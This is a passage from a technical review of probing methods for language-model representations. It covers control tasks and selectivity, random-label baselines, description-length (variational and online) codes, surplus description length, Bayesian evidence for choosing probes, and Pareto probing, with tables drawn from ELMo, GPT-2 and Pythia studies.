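The most effective way to raise selectivity was to make the probe narrow. Cutting an MLP's single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%, so its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Reducing a linear probe to rank 10 raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best for grammatical partners, where it raised the selectivity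 of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech, but for grammatical partners it greatly reduced accuracy on the real labels too.

Dropout, which sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time. It did not reliably help MLPs. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the part-of-speech MLP with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4, while the bilinear probe's selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech but helped the MLPs for grammatical partners.

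The limits that worked did so only in a narrow range of settings, and even the best part-of-speech MLP was less selective than a linear probe with no limits. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, however, the MLP with two hidden layers still found more grammatical partners than the bilinear probe (92.8% compared with 91.0%). They took this as a sign that ELMo stores some syntax in a form that a bilinear probe cannot read. Later researchers compared codelengths on the same control task, partly to get results that depend less on how the probe is set up.

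### Two layers that swap places

Several studies had found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with a baseline, an untrained network that ran on ELMo's own word vectors. The results for linear probes are:

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
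| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer have 0.6 points higher accuracy, but probes on the second have 5.4 points higher selectivity. The second layer is further from the input, so its activations may make it harder for a probe to identify the word. If so, probes on the first layer get part of their accuracy from recognising words whose usual tag they have memorised.

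Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. An MLP probe predicted parts of speech about as accurately from the untrained network (97.1%) as from ELMo's second layer (97.0%), but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so they must be using something that ELMo learned.

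Selectivity rose only because the score on random tags fell, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. A layer that encoded word identity less well and grammar no better would show the same rise. Stanford NLP therefore says the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better. The reversal also does not hold for every probe. For grammatical partners, the bilinear probe had higher accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2) on the first layer. The first layer was also slightly ahead for parts of speech under conditional probing.

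### What the random-label score measures

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. Performance on the control task likewise depends on both the activations and the probe, because a probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activations let it tell the words apart.

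In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2 with a linear probe, an MLP and a prompt. For the prompt, they gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and trained only a set of extra input vectors that led it to produce the tag as its next token. They then repeated all three experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random tags (%) | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags (%) | Random GPT-2, random tags (%) |
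|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the other test, because its accuracy on the random, untrained network was barely above the 12.6% achieved by always choosing the most common tag. The MLP got nearly half the tags right on the same network.

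The conflict arises because scores on random labels depend on the network as well as the probe. In the last column, all three scores were much lower for the random GPT-2 than for the trained one, with the MLP's falling from 69.6% to 45.7%. Training had made words easier to identify from GPT-2's activations, and the probes used this to memorise random tags. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network gave the highest score on random tags, probably because it still received ELMo's trained word vectors.

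The same point follows from the loss in bits. Recall that a probe's loss on a feature Y is H(Y | h) plus its own error, D(q). Write C for the random label and q_C for the probe trained on it. Then

loss on C − loss on Y = H(C | h) − H(Y | h) + D(q_C) − D(q)

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) assumes that the random label is independent of the activations. In that case H(C | h) is simply H(C), and if the two sets of labels have the same entropy, the difference becomes

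I(h; Y) + D(q_C) − D(q)

This is the mutual information plus an error, which is small if the probe fits both tasks about equally well.

That assumption holds if every occurrence of a word gets its own random label. It fails for Hewitt and Liang's tasks, where the word fixes the label. If the activations identify the word, they also determine C, so H(C | h) is zero and the difference is

D(q_C) − D(q) − H(Y | h)

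The difference shows how much worse the probe fits the random labels than the real ones, which depends on how easily this probe learns each task from these activations. Most of it comes from the D terms, which had previously been the error. With a perfect probe, both D terms vanish and only H(Y | h) remains. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, H(Y | h) is a property of English. Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own control, which replaces the activations with a function of the word alone. With perfect probes, the gain over that control is just the information about a word's tag that the sentence provides beyond the word itself.

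### Memorising is not the only way to learn

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise labels, not how well it can compute a feature. Suppose each of 10,000 words has an activation vector of 20 numbers, two of which are random bits a and b, and the feature is a XOR b. An MLP with two hidden units can compute this feature exactly and score 100%. It has far too few weights to memorise random yes-or-no labels for 10,000 words, so it would score little above 50% on the control task. Its selectivity would be over 40 points out of a possible 50, even though the probe itself computed the XOR.

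High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised a label for each word, but the probe may still have computed the feature from simpler ones. The XOR probe is a counterexample to Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes may have combined features in a way that a score on random labels would not reveal. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, where the annotators had marked them as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined one sign that a word is plural with another that it is a proper noun.

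### Labels that no probe could learn

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". This is looser than the 2019 definition, which requires each word to keep its label every time it appears. The difference matters because memorising random labels can help a probe on held-out data only if items from the training data reappear there with the same labels.

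*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to sort prompts into three classes according to the state of the evidence in them. Across thirteen language models, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with the real labels and from 32.6% to 34.1% with the labels shuffled among the prompts, where chance is 33.3%. Any probe, however large, would score near chance with shuffled labels, because what it memorises about them in training doesn't apply to new prompts. Shuffling can therefore expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't be used to assess a probe's capacity.

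Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used a control with the same problem on a model that answers questions about images. They trained linear probes to predict the answer (A, B, C or D) to each of 191 questions and, as a control, assigned each question a random letter. They report selectivity above 25 points at the step where the model produces its answer, and conclude that the probe's capacity does not explain the result. But each question occurs only once, so even a huge MLP should score near chance on the random letters.

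They also drew the four random letters with equal probability, whereas A is the right answer to 71 of the questions. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted A would score 37% on the real answers and about 25% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity of about 12 points. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing random tags in the same proportions as the real tags.

### Position instead of word identity

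A control for word identity helps little when the probe is likely to rely on a different shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied the activations from one step of the reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the activations, for 25 reasoning tasks.

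Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out the position of each step and predicting that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around this. One gives every step at the same position the same random label, just as the 2019 control does for every occurrence of a word. The other keeps the real labels but shuffles them among steps at the same position, so each position retains its success rate. The average AUROCs were:

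| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The random labels show that the probes can identify positions to some extent. The shuffled labels show that this ability helps very little on the real task. The real probes beat the shuffled control on all 25 tasks for both models. The comparison with random labels is stricter, and it gave Qwen a selectivity of −0.021 on a task about judging causes.

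Neither control rules out every shortcut. Some questions may be easier than others, so their activations recover the answer more often at every position. A probe that only detected easy questions would still beat both controls. Shuffling the labels among the steps within each question would test for this shortcut.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a related shuffle on networks that track a running state, such as the nesting of brackets. It gave each sequence the entire list of labels from another sequence, which preserves how labels depend on position. On the bracket task, control probes scored 24.2% to 24.3%, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

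### Keeping the test words out of training

Another way to block memorisation is to test the probe only on words absent from its training set, as Conneau and colleagues did for verb tense. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how language models count the letters in a word. They trained linear probes to predict the count, let no word appear in both the training and test sets, and left out control tasks on the grounds that memorising could not help. This reasoning is sound for whole words but weaker for related ones such as "distribute" and "distributed", which have the same number of i's and could fall on opposite sides of the split.

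Random labels behave differently when the test words are new. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used linear probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early people learn it, from the activations of ten language models. As a control, they shuffled each property's values among the words. The control probes' R² on unseen words ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. (R² is negative when predictions are worse than always giving the average.) Selectivity, which is the raw score minus the control score, is therefore higher than the raw score.

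In Hewitt and Liang's design, a probe that fits random labels well has low selectivity. Testing on words that weren't in the training set reverses this. A probe that overfits the random labels makes more erratic predictions on the test set, which lowers its control R² and raises its selectivity.

The choice of score affected which layer came out best for a property. In the five BERT-style encoder models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in 29.7% of cases by raw R², but in only 7.4% by selectivity, which Tikhomirova and Wulff treat as their main measure. Part of the disagreement between the two scores may reflect differences in how badly the probes overfit in different layers.

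### When subtraction changes the answer

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest record of selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained linear probes for 12 features at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models, with a control for each.

Selectivity was negative throughout for two features: the distance and direction from a word to its grammatical partner, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend heavily on context, while the random labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify from Pythia's activations. The random labels were therefore easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity for both features still rose steadily during training, so a negative value does not mean that the activations lack the feature. Similar caution applies to Hewitt and Liang's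 untrained network, where an MLP probe had a selectivity of −9.0 for grammatical partners.

Wang and colleagues kept the training and test sequences separate for five other features, which concerned how often words occur or follow one another. Control R² was again negative, which pushed selectivity above 1 for some features, although R² itself cannot exceed 1. A fixed selectivity threshold, such as the one in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), therefore means different things under different experimental designs.

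For many features, subtracting the control score barely changed the trend, because the control score stayed nearly constant during training. The selectivity curve was therefore the raw curve shifted up or down. Wang and colleagues examined whether each feature became readable before or after the training loss began to act on it most strongly. When they replaced selectivity with the raw score, the order changed in only two of 24 cases. Subtraction matters more when the control score varies, as it does between linear probes and MLPs or between ELMo's two layers.

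### Choosing a control

The choice of control depends on how the probe might succeed without the feature. If it might rely on a property that many examples share, such as the word or the position, assigning a random label to each value of that property tests whether the probe can exploit it. Shuffling the real labels among examples with the same value tests how much the probe would gain from exploiting it. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, this would shuffle the tags among all occurrences of "love", so the probe could learn only how often the word is a noun or a verb. For both controls, the same values need to occur in the training and test data, and the control labels need to occur in the same proportions as the real ones.

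If a probe may be relying on a visible cue in the text, a researcher can measure how well that cue alone predicts the label. Wang and colleagues probed Pythia for whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common form was right 66.9% of the time, and guessing from the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached about 93%, so at most about eight points of its lead over always guessing the more common form required information beyond that last word. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a set of test questions. Because seen and unseen questions may differ in wording, it requires comparing the probe both with one trained on random labels and with the best classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone.

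Random labels are the wrong control for testing whether the probe itself computes the feature. An experiment can test this by ensuring that the network could not have computed the feature, as Lee and Kondor did by taking each subject and verb from different sentences.

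## Measuring effort: description length and sample size

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but researchers still have to weigh that against the probe's score on the real labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the two in one number, the codelength, which is the number of bits needed to describe the probe plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest full description of the data, counting the description of the model itself.

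### The sender and the receiver

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations h₁, …, hₙ for n words. Alice also has the labels y₁, …, yₙ and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she ignores the activations, she can give every label a codeword of the same length. Each label then costs log₂ K bits, and the uniform code for the whole list has length

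L_uniform = n log₂ K

A uniform code over 45 part-of-speech tags takes 5.49 bits per word, or more than 5 million bits for the 950,028 words in the training data that Hewitt and Liang used.

Alice can do better if she and Bob share a probe that predicts labels from activations. She gives likely labels short codewords and unlikely ones long codewords. A label to which the probe assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits and a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07. The labels together cost

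L_data = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

plus at most one bit for the whole message. This sum is the loss that probes already minimise in training.

But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe. If the bits needed to get it to him were not counted, she could train an enormous probe that memorised every label, and L_data would fall almost to zero. The description length therefore has to include those bits, and Voita and Titov used two codes that account for them in different ways.

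### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights and then the labels, but the weights alone can be longer than the uniform code for the labels. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on one layer of ELMo has about 2.07 million weights, which take 66 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is more than twelve times the length of the uniform code.

Most weights don't need that much precision. Before Alice sees the labels, she and Bob agree on a prior α, which states how probable each value of each weight is. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. The variational codelength is

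L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

where θ stands for the weights. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved away from α, and it is the cost of the probe. The second is the average cost of the labels when the weights come from β. Training minimises the sum of the two.

Suppose α for one weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe works only when the weight is 1, give or take 0.01, the weight takes 6.6 bits to encode. If the weight makes no difference, β can stay equal to α and the weight takes no bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages this, so training removed whole units from the probe.

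### The online code

In the online code Alice never sends a weight. She and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the codelength is

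L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p_θᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the labels in the next block.

We can compare two layers, A and B, on 800 yes-or-no labels split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. For simplicity, we assume that the probe assigns the same probability to every right answer within a block.

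| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: probability of right label | A: bits | B: probability of right label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | | 192 | | 377 |

The uniform code would take 800 bits. After 400 labels the two probes predict equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the layers. B's code is almost twice as long because its probe needed more labels to find the pattern. Codelengths also depend on where the blocks end, so they are comparable only when researchers use the same blocks. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total amount sent.

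### Parts of speech in ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, in which each distinct word has a random tag. Layer 0 is the word vectors that enter ELMo. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits). The accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's because they come from a different held-out set.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Variational, real | Variational, random | Online, real | Online, random |
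|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracy is only 5.6 points higher on the real tags than on the random ones (97.5% against 91.9%), but the variational codelength is 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet those tags still take 64% more bits to send than the real ones.

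Codelength separates the two tasks because Alice has to tell Bob which random tag each distinct word was given. This takes several bits per distinct word on average, whatever the size of the probe. An accuracy score does not count these bits, since the probe gets the tags from its training labels.

The variational code also shows how much of the probe each task needs. The layer 1 probe began with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training on the real tags reduced it to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. Training on the random tags left 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. The training procedure thus found a width for each task, whereas Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a width that would hurt memorisation but not tagging.

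Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across probe sizes and random seeds. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 experiment with ten probes, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy (97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% and 97.48% with another), but not by codelength.

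Unlike the comparison with random tags, the order of layers 1 and 2 has no known right answer, so a stable ranking of them could still be wrong. Layer 1 has the shorter code, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured layer 2. The two measures disagree because selectivity subtracts accuracy on random tags from accuracy on real tags, not because codelength is counted in bits. Subtracting the variational codelength for real tags from the one for random tags gives 385 kilobits for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, which again favours layer 2.

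Voita and Titov's two codes, online and variational, agree on part-of-speech tagging but sometimes differ in their other experiments, although they describe the codes as agreeing. On seven tasks, they compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for layer 2 was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was shorter with the random one (54.3 against 56.8). The codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently for recognising named entities and for classifying relations between nouns. These differences are small, and a ranking based on one code and a difference of a few kilobits deserves little weight.

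### A small probe or few examples

Before this work, researchers had separated real tasks from random baselines either by shrinking the probe or by giving it less training data. A large probe lengthens the variational code, and slow learning lengthens the online code. The two codes still give similar results because, in theory, they approximate the same quantity.

Take every probe in a family, weight it by the prior α, and average the probabilities that these probes assign to the full list of labels. Write the average as p(y₁, …, yₙ | h). The variational codelength works out as

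L_var = −log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ | h) + KL(β ‖ posterior)

where the posterior is the exact distribution over weights once the labels are known. So L_var can never be shorter than the first term, and it equals that term if β is exact. The same probability is also a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | y₁, h) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, h)

Each factor is the predicted probability of the next label given the labels so far. Summing −log₂ of the factors gives the length of an online code with one label per block. An ideal learner therefore needs few labels to find a pattern that can be expressed by a few weights that take few bits to describe.

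Real probes only approximate this. The online code uses a single trained probe in place of the weighted average, and β simplifies the posterior. Voita and Titov note that Blier and Ollivier, who measured description lengths for image classifiers in 2018, found variational codes far longer than online ones. They suspect that the particular variational method caused the difference.

The online code can also give a separate codelength for the probe. If the receiver already had the final probe, Alice could send the labels using only as many bits as that probe's total loss on them, so the remaining bits are attributed to the probe. In the example with 800 labels, suppose the final probe assigns a probability of 0.95 to every correct label on both layers. The labels alone would take 59 bits, which leaves 133 bits for the probe on layer A and 318 for the one on layer B.

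Attributing this remainder to the probe was at first only an intuition, because every bit in the message describes a label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They showed that, on average, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, relative to the distribution of weights that the same training procedure would produce from other possible labels. The theorem needs a condition that fails if the network fits its training data badly, or if it memorises so thoroughly that the labels can almost be recovered from the weights. Of 99 image classifiers that they trained on one dataset, three had a negative remainder, and all three had fitted their training data very poorly. A control task pushes a probe toward memorising, so the split between probe and data may be least reliable on such a task.

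Neither code shows whether the network or the probe computed the feature. Take the two random bits a and b again. A probe that stores one label for each combination of bits needs 1 bit the first time a combination appears and none after that, so it can encode any number of labels for a XOR b in 4 bits. It would still need 4 bits if the network had already supplied the product ab. A short code does rule out a probe that learned a great deal from its labels, beyond what its architecture and training procedure gave it.

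### When more data reverses the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, objected that codelength depends on the dataset as much as on the representation. Their argument uses the curve L(n), the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on n labeled ones. An ordinary probing score is the height of this curve at one value of n. Mutual information corresponds to its height as n goes to infinity, given a flexible enough probe. The online codelength, with one label per block, is the area under the curve from zero to n. If the curves for two representations cross, small and large datasets can give opposite rankings.

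Their example is parity, the many-bit version of XOR. Each input is a list of d random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed, secret set of positions are 1. One representation holds only a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, while the other holds the raw bits.

Let d be 100 and α be 0.1. With the noisy copy, a probe can do no better than give the copied value a 90% probability, so each label takes 0.469 bits on average, however much data the probe has seen. With the raw bits, suppose the probe finds the secret rule by solving equations, one per example. If an equation follows from the earlier ones, the probe can already compute the label and Alice sends nothing; otherwise she sends 1 bit. At most 100 equations can be independent, so the labels never take more than 100 bits in total. The noisy copy has the shorter code up to about 213 labels (0.469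 × 213 ≈ 100), and the raw bits do after that. At 1,000 labels, the noisy copy needs 469 bits and the raw bits need 100.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* how larger datasets can favour more complex models. The expected number of bits needed to send N labels with a given model is a fixed number for the model plus N times a number per label. With enough labels, a complex model that needs fewer bits per label therefore gives a shorter total than a simple model that needs more. They trained networks on images of digits that carried an easy but unreliable colour cue, and the networks switched from one cue to another with more data, much as the theory predicts. Probes may behave the same way, relying on a crude cue in a small dataset and a better one in a large dataset. *Pareto Probing* (2020) keeps the model and label terms separate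 by comparing accuracy at each level of complexity.

In the parity example, the better representation also depends on the researcher's purpose. The raw bits are better for an engineer with plenty of labels. But a network would pass along the raw bits if it had computed nothing, while a noisy copy of the label suggests that it had computed the parity imperfectly. The ranking for large datasets, which favors the raw bits, is therefore misleading about what the network computed. That ranking also depends on a probe that can solve equations. If the secret rule picks at least two bits, the best linear probe on the raw bits outputs one half for every input, so it needs 1 bit to encode each label and the noisy copy ranks higher at every dataset size.

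### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues proposed to fix the quality of the predictor in advance instead of the amount of data. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task. The surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε, for as long as the curve is above the line:

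SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

The ε sample complexity is the point where the curve reaches the line:

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Neither measure grows once the probe's loss reaches the target ε. If the data run out before then, both methods can give a lower bound instead of a ranking.

They tested this on ELMo's part-of-speech task with ε = 0.1. The losses and codelengths here are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

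| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 461 labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss, 474,838 labels | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | over 40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| ε sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The word vectors of layer 0 rank first by codelength with 461 labels, but last by a wide margin with 474,838. A probe on layer 1 needed about half as many labels to reach the tolerance as a probe on layer 2, even though their final losses were nearly the same (0.08 and 0.09).

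The table also shows that learning may account for little of a long codelength. A predictor with a constant loss of 0.1 would need about 47,000 nats to encode the 474,838 labels, which is most of layer 1's total. On large datasets, the ordinary codelength mainly reflects the errors that remain after training, and the surplus isolates the part due to learning.

A second experiment used handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the digits, ranked best by both loss and codelength. With 31,936 images, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles ranked best by both. A probe on that layer reached the tolerance after 3,395 labels, while a probe on the raw pixels needed all 31,936 and a probe on the autoencoder's code never reached it.

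The new measures make the choice explicit but don't remove it. In the parity example, a tolerance of 0.1 bits favours the raw bits, because a probe on the noisy copy never gets its loss below 0.469 bits, while a tolerance of 0.5 bits favours the noisy copy, where a probe reaches that loss almost at once. For comparing representations, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance ε, so that ε is known to be achievable. They acknowledge that both measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

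A later variant avoids choosing ε. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the final model would pay for n new examples:

EDL = L_online − n × (final loss on test data)

They apply it to fine-tuning, which changes the whole language model, and ask whether a few examples brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. This question is close to the one about probes. They show that labels drawn at random for each example have an expected EDL of zero, because nothing in them carries over to new data. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would have a positive EDL, because each word keeps its tag in the test set.

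### The choice of prior

One objection to the variational code is that the number of bits needed to encode a weight depends on the prior that Alice and Bob agreed on. The weight in the earlier example took 6.6 bits under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. It takes 9.3 bits with a standard deviation of 10 and 75 bits with 0.1, although the probe and its predictions are the same. The activations don't determine which prior is right. The online code has no explicit prior, but the starting weights and the training procedure have a similar effect, because they make some patterns easier to learn than others.

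Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, responded by letting the data choose. Their measure is the evidence, which is the averaged probability p(y₁, …, yₙ | h) from above, now calculated separately for each combination P of architecture and prior:

evidence(P) = ∫ p_θ(y₁, …, yₙ | h) α_P(θ) dθ

They compute the evidence for linear probes and for MLPs with one or two hidden layers, over a range of strengths of weight decay, which is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. They then choose the P that gives each representation the highest evidence. A probe that is too simple gives the true labels a low probability, and so does one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over too many possible lists of labels. For ten yes-or-no labels, a family that gives all 1,024 possible lists equal probability needs 10 bits to specify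 the right one, while a family that gives equal probability to only 16 lists, including the right one, needs 4.

Alice would also have to send Bob the choice of P. Specifying one of three architectures and one strength of weight decay takes only a few bits, so leaving it out changes the measure little. In one experiment, however, Immer and colleagues gave every weight its own strength of weight decay. These strengths can carry a lot of information about the labels, and the evidence doesn't include the bits needed to send them.

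Their results on 28 language tasks go against a fixed rule for choosing probes. On most tasks about single words or pairs of words, the evidence was higher for an MLP than for a linear probe. But a linear probe could also be too complex. On German parts of speech with BERT's activations, a linear probe with too little weight decay fitted its training data much better than new data. When each weight had its own decay strength, the best linear probes for English parts of speech had many weights that were practically zero.

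BERT did less well in the comparison of networks than many expected. FastText's fixed word vectors had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for every single-word task in Turkish, where fastText had also outperformed BERT in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments. Immer and colleagues attributed the Turkish result to word structure, because Turkish words are chains of meaningful parts and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words. In all six languages, BERT was better at naming the grammatical relation between two words.

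They also report that random representations never came out best. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they gave each occurrence of a word a fresh list of random numbers, which held no information about the text. An untrained network does hold such information, so it is a much harder baseline to beat.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different limitation. The evidence is a single number for how well a representation suits a task, so it can't be used to distinguish between rival explanations of why the representation suits the task.

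### Description-length probes since 2025

Most recent studies use the online code, which requires no special probe and only repeats ordinary training on larger and larger subsets of the data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe outside the study of activations, to test whether the input words that an explanation method marks as important can predict the model's answer.

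*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with random-label controls to study Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. To save memory, the paper's method updates one probe continuously on a mixture of new and old examples, whereas Voita and Titov trained a new probe for each block. By its criterion, a good probe should need at least as many bits for the random labels as the uniform code does. This is reasonable when each example gets its own random label, but it would be too strict for Hewitt and Liang's control, since Voita and Titov's codes for the random tags at layer 1 were about ten times shorter than the uniform code.

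Many studies report a compression score instead of the codelength, but not all of them define it the same way. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for features of speech sounds in models of word formation, divides the uniform codelength by the online one, so higher is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower is better. ELMo's layer 1 would score 53 by the first definition and 0.019 by the second.

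The subphoneme study covers several languages, so it normalizes by the uniform code's length to compare datasets of different sizes. The resulting compression score can still depend on dataset size. In the parity example, the description length for the raw bits is 100 bits however many labels there are, so their score is 10 with 1,000 labels and 100 with 10,000. The noisy copy's score is 2.1 in both cases.

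## Accuracy at each level of probe capacity

A codelength adds the number of bits needed to describe a probe to the number needed to correct its mistakes, so a simple, inaccurate probe and a complex, accurate one can have the same total. Researchers can also keep the two quantities separate by training many probes of different capacities on the same activations and plotting each probe's accuracy against its complexity. Each probe gives one point, and together the points form a curve.

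The accuracy curve matters most when one representation scores higher with low-capacity probes and another scores higher with high-capacity probes. Suppose linear probes of every rank from 1 to 10 score 80% on representation A, while on representation B they score 50% up to rank 4 and 95% from rank 5. Testing only rank 3 would favor A, and testing only rank 8 would favor B. The full curves show that even a rank-1 probe can recover the feature roughly from A, while probes of rank 5 or higher can recover it more accurately from B.

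*Pareto Probing* treats the choice of probe as a problem with two goals, high accuracy and low complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a frontier. One representation dominates another if its frontier has higher accuracy at every level of complexity.

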